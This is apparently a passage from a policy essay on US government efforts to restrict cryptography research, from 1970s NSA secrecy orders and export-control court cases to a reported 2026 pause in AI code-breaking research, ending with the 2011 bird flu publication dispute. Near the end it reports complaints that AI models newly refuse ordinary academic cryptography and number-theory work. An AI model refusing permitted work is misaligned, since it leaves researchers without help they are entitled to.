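The following July, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's work. He warned that its papers and a coming symposium on cryptography might break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which require a licence to export weapons. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

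The threat was plausible because the regulations put cipher equipment on the same list as weapons and also covered "technical data". According to Pierce, that term included any unclassified information that someone could use to design or make a listed item, and any technology that advanced the state of the art in an area of military importance. An appeals court observed in 1978 that the basic principles of the diesel engine would count as technical data, since military trucks were on the list. A wilful violation could bring two years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

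Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, who concluded that publishing was legal but could not rule out a prosecution. By Hellman's account, the lawyer said the university would defend him but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students had planned to present their own papers, but after talking to their families they stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them. As an employee, he was easier for Stanford to defend. The symposium went ahead in October 1977, and nobody was charged.

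A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. Johnson (1998) agrees in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a declassified NSA history, but adds that Meyer had been promoting the idea inside the agency, which was considering it along with several others.

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected Meyer's reading of the law, advising that the arms regulations were an unconstitutional prior restraint when applied to cryptographic ideas that private scientists had developed. The department never published this opinion, which became public in February 1980 through a congressional inquiry, according to the House Committee on Government Operations in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Until then, researchers facing the legal threat did not know that the Justice Department thought it invalid.

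The regulations stayed in force, and six years later the Office of Legal Counsel was still objecting to them in *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984). It accepted that the government could require a licence from a company that helped a foreign firm develop military technology. It did not think the government could require one from a university lecturer, or from an engineer discussing theory with foreign friends at home, merely because a listener might take the information abroad. A ban on AI research would have to cover university lecturers as well as companies.

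### Secrecy orders on two inventions

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, designed a cipher device with the help of an NSF grant, and a university foundation applied for a patent. On 21 April 1978 he received a secrecy order, which the NSA had requested. He could discuss the device only with federal agents, under penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order included no reason, end date or way to appeal.

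Davida could hardly have complied with the order, because his department had been giving his technical report to anyone who asked and he had described some of the work in a grant proposal. The order also required him to name the people he had sent the report to, which would have involved his colleagues in the case. He first heard of the order by telephone, while several students waited in his office and listened.

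At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a voice scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai and colleagues in Seattle. Their "phasorphone" disguised speech on telephones and citizens' band radio and cost about $100. According to TIME, NSA officials had offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, and the inventors had refused both.

A declassified NSA article, quoted by a reader in the comments on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), shows that the agency was divided over the scrambler. Its research staff and the branch that protects American communications opposed a secrecy order because the device used techniques that were already public, while the branch that intercepts foreign communications wanted one. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director since July 1977, decided to "err on the side of national security".

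Both sets of inventors went to the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Inman later told Congress that Davida's order had been a well-meant attempt to enforce a limit that others had already passed, and that a mid-level employee had been able to make the decision. He also complained that Nicolai's order had given the scrambler excellent publicity.

These two reversals were unusual. Defence agencies had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders in forty years, and the House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether one was justified. But most of the orders covered work that was already secret. Of the 243 issued in 1979, 200 were for patent applications that arrived marked as classified. Inventors had a right to compensation, but they had made only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, and the committee called the right "more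 illusory than real".

The Invention Secrecy Act also had an obvious gap, since it applied only to people who sought patents. Inman said there would have been no question of a secrecy order if Davida had published his device in an academic journal instead. The law would therefore do little to stop AI researchers from posting their methods online.

### Inman's case for control

Inman thought open research could hurt the NSA. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the agency could not break, or read about a weakness in a cipher they already used and replace it. Publications might also expose weaknesses in American codes, which were hard to replace quickly. Wallerstein notes that some equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030.

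These were serious concerns, but the agency could not explain them fully without revealing which codes it could read. To avoid trouble, Hellman had asked NSA staff which topics to leave alone, but they would not tell him. He also thought secrecy could be harmful, because businesses were beginning to store and send valuable information by computer and would be exposed to thieves and spies without good public ciphers.

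An internal panel told Inman he could do nothing, seek a new law, or ask researchers to cooperate voluntarily. He first sought a new law, and his lawyers drafted a Cryptologic Information Protection Act. It would have let a board restrict sensitive information for up to five years, with prison terms of up to five years for violators. Johnson calls the draft "basically dead on arrival". Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer Pentagon controls on business and universities.

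Inman therefore went to talk to academics. At Berkeley, the faculty were openly hostile for an hour, until the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked them how they would deal with the problem if Inman were telling the truth. The discussion then turned to possible compromises. In early 1979, Inman made his case in what Johnson describes as the first public speech by an NSA director.

The NSA was reviewing cryptography grant proposals for the NSF. In 1980 it objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA cipher, and offered to discuss funding them itself. Adleman feared that NSA money would make his work classified. The NSF funded both men, but the award to Adleman required him to report results that might need classification and to wait up to sixty days for a decision. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objected to the same terms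 for Rivest and negotiated different ones.

Reviewing proposals is a poor way to prevent a discovery, because researchers often do not know what they will find. The NSA had earlier approved the grant Rivest used when he helped invent RSA. According to the agency's internal history, his proposal was so general that the NSA "did not spot the threat".

### What voluntary review achieved

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group at Inman's request. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory prepublication review and rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 they recommended a voluntary trial:

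1. The NSA would say which subjects it wanted to see.
2. An author would send a manuscript to the agency and to a journal at the same time.
3. The agency would promptly suggest any changes, cuts or delays, and explain them as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. The author and the journal could still ignore the advice.

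Hellman supported the plan, but Davida cast the only vote against it. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers for review. The NSA thought that two of them affected national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Johnson likewise reports that reviewers asked for very few changes, most of them easy to make. The NSA even helped to lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, who thanked the agency.

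Sources disagree about how many researchers took part. Pierce calls the scheme a failure and quotes the journalist James Bamford, who wrote in a 1982 book that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That is hard to reconcile with 46 submissions from a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year. Some of the submissions may have come from a few cooperative institutions, such as MIT, which already routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA.

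The NSA worried most about a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough. Since authors sent their work to the agency and to colleagues or journals simultaneously, such a paper could spread before anyone at the agency had read it, and the scheme had no way to prevent this. The scheme worked well for papers that needed small changes but offered little protection against a result like RSA, where the central idea was the sensitive part. The same is true of most methods that an AI research ban would target.

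Voluntary review lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Wallerstein had warned in 1982 that the review depended on unusual conditions: a few dozen researchers who mostly knew each other, an expert agency that could judge their work, and very few problem papers. AI research today meets none of these conditions, yet in 2026 the NSA again asked for voluntary restraint, this time over code-breaking research by AI.

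Inman later thought he had overestimated the danger. Foreign governments and companies were slow to use the new ciphers, so the NSA lost less intelligence than he had feared. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he were deciding again, he would want to know how soon good ciphers could be available to protect American companies, and he mentioned the theft of F-35 fighter design data. Hellman had been right about the need for public cryptography, but he said that his ego had driven him during the dispute and that he had not considered carefully enough whether publishing was right.

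### Directive 189

The dispute over cryptography was part of a wider one about whether the Soviet Union was benefiting from open American science. A National Academy of Sciences panel that examined the question in 1982 concluded that a policy of "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken the country's technology, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

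In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which largely adopted the panel's approach. Its policy is that the products of fundamental research, defined as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If officials need to control federally funded research at a university or laboratory, they should classify it. They may not otherwise restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified work, except where a statute allows it.

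The directive gives universities a clear rule and rules out a vague middle category of "sensitive" results. George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed it in 2001. However, it is fairly weak protection against an AI research ban, because a later president can replace it and Congress can override it with a statute. It also excludes proprietary research, which now includes much of the most advanced AI work.

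### From papers to programs

Controlling products was easier than controlling ideas. In the 1970s the NSA had already influenced the design of DES, IBM's government-approved cipher. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the agency wanted to cut the cipher's key from 64 bits to 48, and the NSA and IBM compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so losing eight bits made DES 256 times easier to break by trial and error.

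Export rules let officials limit the length of encryption keys in many products. Maintaining separate domestic and export versions of a program was expensive and confusing, so a company that sold in both markets had a reason to use the weaker encryption everywhere. The export rules thus reduced the use of strong encryption inside the United States, where no law limited it.

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, undermined this arrangement in 1991 by releasing Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary users strong encryption. Copies soon reached the internet and spread abroad. Federal prosecutors in California began investigating in 1993 whether the release was an illegal export. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why, so no court decided whether putting a program on an American server counted as exporting it.

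In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book. The government did not try to stop bookshops from exporting it. For a later version, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages and turned them back into a working program. The export rules made some tedious work for PGP's foreign users, who eventually had the same encryption as Americans.

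Americans who took a laptop with PGP on it abroad could need an export licence until the State Department created a personal-use exemption in February 1996, according to EFF's *ITAR, AER, and Encryption Export Archive*.

### Karn's book and disk

In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of many ciphers. The department said the book was in the public domain and needed no licence. Karn then asked about a disk containing source code from the book. In May the State Department (1994) replied that the disk was a "defense article" and required a licence.

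Officials pointed out that the disk was not an exact copy of the printed text, because it stored each program in its own file, which a user could easily turn into working software. The difference was small, since anyone with the book could type the programs in.

Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled against him. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that source code was speech. But he thought the government was regulating the disk because foreigners could use it to encrypt messages, not to suppress what the code expressed. Courts apply a more lenient test to such regulation. The judge also refused to second-guess the government about the danger to national security.

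An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the Commerce Department had taken over regulating most encryption exports. The department was not much more permissive. In a refusal letter that Karn posted on his website, it offered to reconsider if the applicant named specific users, uses and countries. A company with foreign customers could meet that condition, but someone who wanted to publish code for anyone to read could not.

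### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper and in source code. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, and officials told him he would need a licence for both. They did not concede that the paper was exempt until 1995, after he had sued.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein three times between April 1996 and August 1997. She held that source code was speech and that the State Department's licensing scheme, and later the Commerce Department's, was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

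In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld her last ruling by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher explained that cryptographers write source code to express ideas to each other precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing rules applied directly to this expression. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. The rules also set no firm deadline for a final decision and gave rejected applicants no right to go to court.

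Fletcher stressed that the decision was narrow. The majority did not hold that all software was speech, and it left open whether the First Amendment protected object code, the version a machine runs. It also did not rule out all restrictions on encryption code. A licensing system with clear standards, short deadlines and court review might have survived. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought people mostly used encryption source code as a tool, so regulating its export was like regulating the export of a machine.

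In September 1999 the court agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the May ruling. That ruling is therefore not binding precedent, although many summaries treat it as settled law that code is speech and that export controls on it are invalid. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the judges sent the case back to Patel. She dismissed it in 2003, after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's research. Bernstein's lasting victories are Patel's rulings, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

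Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him he would need a licence for most of them. As with Karn, officials allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but not the same chapter in electronic form. A district judge ruled for the government, reasoning that source code was mainly functional.

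The appeals court reversed that judgment in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a ruling that still stands, unlike the one in Bernstein. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

But the court did not decide whether Junger could export his programs. It said judges should consider what code does when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it, and it applied the more lenient test used in Karn's case. That test requires the government to show that a rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts no more speech than necessary. The judges accepted that national security could sometimes outweigh protected speech, but found that the evidence so far did not settle whether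 it did in this case. They sent the case back because the export rules had just changed.

### Corley and what code does

The next major ruling favoured restriction. Film studios encrypted DVDs to prevent copying, and in 1999 a Norwegian teenager and others released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. Eric Corley's hacker magazine, *2600*, posted it online. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans distributing tools designed to break such protection.

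In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court agreed that computer code could be speech, but still upheld an order forbidding Corley to post DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs, or knowingly link to it. The judges reasoned that the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock a DVD, which almost anyone could use without understanding the code, and not the ideas it conveyed to programmers. Corley argued there were narrower ways to protect films, but the lenient test the court applied did not require the government to choose the least restrictive one.

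A government trying to restrict AI methods would probably rely on *Corley* more than on any of the encryption cases. Its lawyers could argue that the ban applied to a program because it made training cheaper, regardless of the ideas it expressed. That argument would be weaker against a paper explaining the same method in words and equations, because a paper does nothing until a person acts on it. But a competent programmer or an AI system can often write the program from the paper, so a ban limited to working code would be much easier to get around, though it would also be easier to defend in court.

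*Corley* is also an imperfect guide because the studios could identify a specific product and a direct harm, which would be hard to do for a training method. The order bound Corley and his magazine, but its practical effect was limited because copies of DeCSS remained easy to find elsewhere.

### Why the government relaxed its rules

The government loosened its encryption controls in stages. The table leaves out minor exceptions and the embargoed countries, to which most exports remained illegal.

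| Date | What exporters could send abroad under the easier rules | Number of possible keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | About 1.1 trillion |
| December 1996 | Products with 56-bit keys, if the company promised to develop key recovery, a way for officials to obtain users' keys | About 72 quadrillion |
| December 1998 | Products with 56-bit keys, without that promise | About 72 quadrillion |
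| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after one technical review, and published source code, after a notice to the government | No limit |

The 1996 change also moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods. The government still controlled encryption software, but President Clinton wrote in his order that this was because of what the software could do, not because of any information it might convey. Patel had ruled seven months earlier that source code was speech, so the wording looks like a defence against further lawsuits.

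Civil liberties groups often credit the courts with the much larger relaxation of export controls in 2000, and the timing is consistent with that view. The administration announced the new policy on 16 September 1999, four months after losing *Bernstein* on appeal and two weeks before the appeals court withdrew its ruling. A defeat in the Supreme Court could have limited the government's powers more than relaxing the rules voluntarily.

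Industry had been pressing for the same change for years. *Keys to the Code* (Government Executive, 1997) describes how Microsoft and other companies wanted to sell their best security products abroad, while the NSA and FBI publicly defended limits on key length. The National Research Council's panel recommended looser controls in 1996, and by 1999 more than half the House was sponsoring a bill to loosen them. The council cautioned, however, that ending the controls would not guarantee American companies a foreign market, since customers take time to adopt new products.

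The foreign supply of encryption products made the restrictions harder to justify. Johnson cites a March 1994 study that counted 1,952 encryption products developed and distributed in 33 countries. A foreign buyer who was refused an American product could therefore look for one elsewhere. The count does not measure how many people used the products or how good they were, and Inman remembered demand as weak.

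The encryption that American companies were free to export was also becoming too weak for a bank to trust. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Bernstein's case, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. It tested roughly 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 56-bit key in about nine days and every 40-bit key in about twelve seconds.

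According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the NSA came to support looser export controls in the late 1990s, partly because technology and its own mission had changed since the Cold War.

Commercial pressure and the availability of foreign encryption products probably explain most of the relaxation for retail products, since the changes of 1996 and 1998 closely followed industry's demands and the government made them without a final defeat in court. The court cases better explain the looser rules for published source code. Software companies had less to gain from the freedom to give code away, but Bernstein and Junger were demanding that freedom, and granting it removed the main reason for their lawsuits.

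A ban on AI research would face the same commercial pressure, since better methods save developers money. Foreign supply would also undermine it, as it would a born-secret law, unless other leading countries joined in. In the encryption dispute, security eventually became an argument for openness, because American banks and companies needed strong ciphers to protect themselves. Supporters of an AI ban do not expect a similar reversal, because they think more capable methods would endanger every country, including the one that invented them.

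## The 2026 pause in AI cryptography research at the NSA's request

In autumn 2026, three American AI companies reportedly stopped using AI to look for ways to break encryption because the NSA asked them to. The request was to stop the research itself, whereas in the disputes of 1975–2000 the agency had mostly tried to control what cryptographers published or exported. Much of the public evidence comes from anonymous sources, and some important details were still secret on 8 December.

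### From private talks to a public warning

While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography, and both companies reported them to the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the subject privately since the summer, with Google involved to a lesser extent. The companies told officials that their AI was making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computation.

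In August 2026, the NSA already had a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing new models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the agency's text, which attributed some of the urgency to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. The agency added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, called for the same change that day, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

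Officials also tried to prevent panic, saying in a separate joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (EconoTimes, *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). The chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, 2026).

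The two companies acknowledged their findings on 5 December in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each published. They said the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also planned to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

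The warning revealed to foreign code-breakers that there was something to find and that AI had found it. The American hydrogen bomb test of 1952 had given Soviet physicists a similar hint. The government could hardly have avoided this, because few organisations would replace their encryption years early without being told why.

### What the companies stopped doing

Constantin sets out the order in which news of the pause emerged. The Information reported at the end of November that OpenAI had kept its AI away from the mathematics of breaking encryption. A few days later, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their work at the NSA's request. On 6 December Reuters reported, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that Google had also effectively stopped its cryptography research in November. One source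 said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Reuters gave no starting date for OpenAI.

The research may not have stopped completely. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, cites a Financial Times report that the NSA wanted any further work confined to small teams cooperating with the agency (Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*). In their joint statement, the companies also wrote in the present tense about testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied, but Reuters' sources said all three had paused.

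The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was working with the companies to defend them against foreign intelligence services targeting "their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It added that the collaboration would let companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*).

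The NSA neither confirmed nor denied that it had asked for a pause, as DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*. Several news organisations reported the request, so it very probably happened, but its exact terms are unclear.

### Rules under consideration

Reuters' two sources said the NSA had shared a set of proposed rules with AI companies:

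- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from code-breaking research that uses AI.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

The first-look rule would close a gap in the voluntary review scheme of the 1980s, under which a major discovery could spread before the NSA read about it. It would also let the agency decide whether to warn the public about a flaw or quietly use it against foreign governments. In this case the agency issued a warning, but only after months of private talks.

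Anthropic has already introduced restrictions like those in the third proposal. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption* that on 8 December the company changed its usage policy to bar customers from using its model, Claude, to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The ban also covers solving the mathematical problems that such cryptography depends on. Grubbs quotes the company as saying that its safeguards apply to all customers, including those in its Cyber Verification Program. Customers may still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in cryptography code.

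Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards might also block legitimate work, including designing new cryptography and some research in "number theory and computational complexity theory". It expected them to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on Opus, one of its models. That figure is a poor measure of the effect on cryptographers, who are a tiny share of the company's users. It could be that low even if a few hundred specialists lost access for most of their work.

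Nobody outside the government seemed to know what legal authority the NSA's proposals would rest on. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, which agency would police them, how widely they would apply or how the NSA would enforce a clearance rule. The government often requires clearances for private employees who do sensitive work for it, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

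The laws used in earlier disputes would help the NSA only a little. Secrecy orders apply only to people who seek patents, and in 1978 Justice Department lawyers rejected licensing for privately developed cryptographic ideas. Export controls might reach a company that shares controlled technology with foreign staff, but they would be hard to apply to an American mathematician working alone.

A court is unlikely to examine any of this as long as companies comply voluntarily. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) calls the agency's action a directive, while Reuters calls it a request. The difference matters legally because a company that has received only a request has no order to challenge. It may matter less in practice, since AI companies need the government's goodwill when they release new models.

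### The case for government control

In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, defended the government's role. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". He presented encryption as a "special case" because of the government's strong interest in it, so his argument doesn't imply that officials should control AI research in general.

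Microsoft president Brad Smith went further two days later. According to Grubbs, he suggested that governments might reserve some dangerous AI capabilities, including breaking encryption, for their own institutions and national laboratories.

One reason for a pause is the danger of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A pause reduces that danger because spies cannot steal results that nobody has produced. The concern was reasonable, since Soviet spies quickly got bomb plans out of Los Alamos, a military site, and AI companies mostly police their own security.

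A pause also gives defenders time. A developer can often fix a software bug within weeks, but replacing a cryptographic standard takes years because equipment and software all over the world have to be changed. Publishing an attack during that time would help anyone who could use it, while most of the people at risk could do nothing. VandeHei, who is broadly sympathetic to the government, calls its approach "smart, proactive thinking".

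These arguments support keeping existing results secret better than they support halting research. A company could keep its methods secret and continue looking for weaknesses, ideally under better security. Officials may have doubted that companies could protect new findings, but the NSA has not publicly explained its reasoning.

### Objections from cryptographers and others

Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the restrictions would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not.

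The discoveries give his argument some support. GCHQ had its secret ciphers to itself for three to six years before outsiders found them. OpenAI and Anthropic, working separately, each found weaknesses within what they describe as "recent months". The two competitors have not said whether they found the same ones, but they reached the same area of research at about the same time.

But both companies were using unreleased models among the most capable in the world, and further progress may take a great deal of computation. Without such models, a country would find this work harder to repeat than Clifford Cocks's half-page cipher. The United States cannot own the mathematics, but it might keep a lead for as long as the research needs scarce hardware.

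How long that lead would last is uncertain. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese researchers are working on the same problems, a pause that began in early October would eliminate the lead by early January.

That calculation is probably too simple. The 90-day figure refers to the general abilities of AI models, not to progress in code-breaking. American companies have continued to improve their models during the pause, so they could resume the research with better tools than they had in October. But a successful theft could end the lead much sooner.

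In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, Castro (2026) argues that limiting the search for weaknesses would leave Americans, including their government, more exposed to attack. He favours open research with responsible disclosure, in which researchers first report a flaw privately to the people who can fix it.

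Castro also gives reasons not to trust the government to protect encryption. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys the government could obtain. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it. The NSA later secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys, and the standards agency withdrew the affected method after the scandal.

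Open research is especially useful now because many organisations are about to adopt the new standards. Cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic called such testing best practice and cited the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Yet Anthropic's new safeguards cover attacks on both today's standards and their post-quantum replacements. If those safeguards keep legitimate researchers from testing the replacements, a flaw could stay hidden until they are widely used. IBM's secrecy about differential cryptanalysis similarly harmed the designers of other ciphers.

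Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but he thinks broad restrictions could be a catastrophe for public research. He writes that colleagues have already been unable to get leading models to help with ordinary academic work that the same models would have done a few weeks earlier. Engineers replacing vulnerable systems need the same kind of help, so poorly designed safeguards could slow them down. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and independent researchers go without.

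In the longer term, Grubbs expects some American cryptographers to move to Europe and others to join AI companies, where their work would be effectively secret. Talented students from abroad might not come to the United States. In his view, the NSA "could win the next Crypto War without firing a shot". This would be a larger change than anything the agency achieved in the 1970s, when researchers could keep working with pen and paper. They still can, but Grubbs thinks that doing so now would mean giving up one of the most powerful tools in their field.

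His longer-term predictions assume that the restrictions will be broad and permanent, which was not clear on 8 December. He is more convincing about the immediate effects, which he and his colleagues can observe. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that leading companies and independent experts also think controls would harm national security.

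A clearance rule would be hardest on foreign researchers. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and would have to seek exemptions or limit important projects to American staff. KMS Fusion appears to have accepted a similar limit in the 1970s, but that was one company with one project. Mathematicians who are barred from reading their own results can still remember them, and might continue the work in another country.

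### The June 2026 order against two models

Six months earlier, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department had used a formal legal power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. An October analysis in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, described the government's growing control over releases as a licensing system in practice.

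The June order restricted only products, so Anthropic's researchers could still study how to build better models, and other people could still publish on the subject. The order was also easy to enforce, because a company can switch off access to a model that it runs on its own computers. But nobody can withdraw a mathematical method once other people know it.

The order may still have affected how the companies responded to the NSA. They had just seen that the government could take a company's best products off the market for almost three weeks. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and compares the NSA's scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime". No source reports that officials threatened anyone over cryptography, but a company in this position has good reasons to agree to a request.

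### How closely the pause resembles a ban on AI research

The pause went further than most earlier American attempts to restrict research, because it stopped some of the research itself as well as its publication. It also suggests that a government can get leading AI companies to give up a line of research quickly and without a new law. Supporters of a wider ban can reasonably find this somewhat encouraging.

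The pause was far easier to arrange, however, than MIRI's draft treaty would be. Officials had to persuade only three companies, all American, which controlled the computers that ran their best models. The treaty would have to cover thousands of skilled researchers in many countries, including those who need only a small computing cluster.

The companies also gave up little of commercial value, because they do not make money by breaking encryption and need secure encryption themselves. Better training methods, by contrast, cut the cost of their main product, so a company that stopped looking for them would expect to lose customers to any rival that continued. Even the narrow pause frustrated some of the companies' researchers, according to Reuters.

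Cryptography also has a clearer boundary than AI research, since an attack on a named standard is fairly specific. Even so, Anthropic could not write a safeguard without affecting number theory. A rule against making AI more efficient would have no list of standards to refer to.

The secrecy did not last long either. The talks stayed private from the summer until late November. Within about a week of the first report, journalists had published the companies' names, two of the starting dates and the proposed rules, though the methods had not become public by 8 December. A secret research ban would probably leak in the same way, but MIRI's version would be a public treaty, and only the prohibited methods would need to stay secret.

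Finally, the danger in cryptography should shrink as organisations replace their old systems. Messages that spies have already collected will remain at risk, but an attack on a standard that nobody still uses is much less useful. The government could therefore end the pause after a few years without defeating its purpose. A method for training more capable AI would not become harmless in this way, because there is no safer standard for the rest of the world to move to.

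## The dispute over publishing bird flu experiments, 2011–2012

In 2011 two research groups altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked them to leave their methods out of the published papers, then changed its mind about three months later. Over the following years the US government shifted its attention from the papers to the experiments, much as the NSA did in cryptography between the 1970s and 2026.

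The virus, H5N1, rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not pass easily between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin studied the question in ferrets, which researchers often use to predict how flu would spread among people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

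The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, funded both studies, according to *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012). The funding gave American officials a reason to review a Dutch laboratory's paper and some influence over its authors.

### The request to leave out the methods

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the US government, read both papers in autumn 2011. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the main result mattered for public health because it showed that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals and so might cause a pandemic, but the details would also let other people make such a virus. In December the board therefore recommended that the journals print the conclusions and omit whatever would allow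 direct misuse. It could only advise, so the authors and journals were free to refuse.

The cuts would have kept only part of the work secret. Other laboratories had already learned from news of the result that such a virus was possible, and the board noted that both groups had used well-known techniques. A skilled laboratory could have tried to repeat the work without the missing text, though it would probably have needed more time.

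### No way to share the full text selectively

Health officials who track flu in birds could use the omitted material to recognise a dangerous strain, and vaccine planners could use it to decide which strains to prepare for. The board wanted these people to have the full text and everyone else to read the shortened version.

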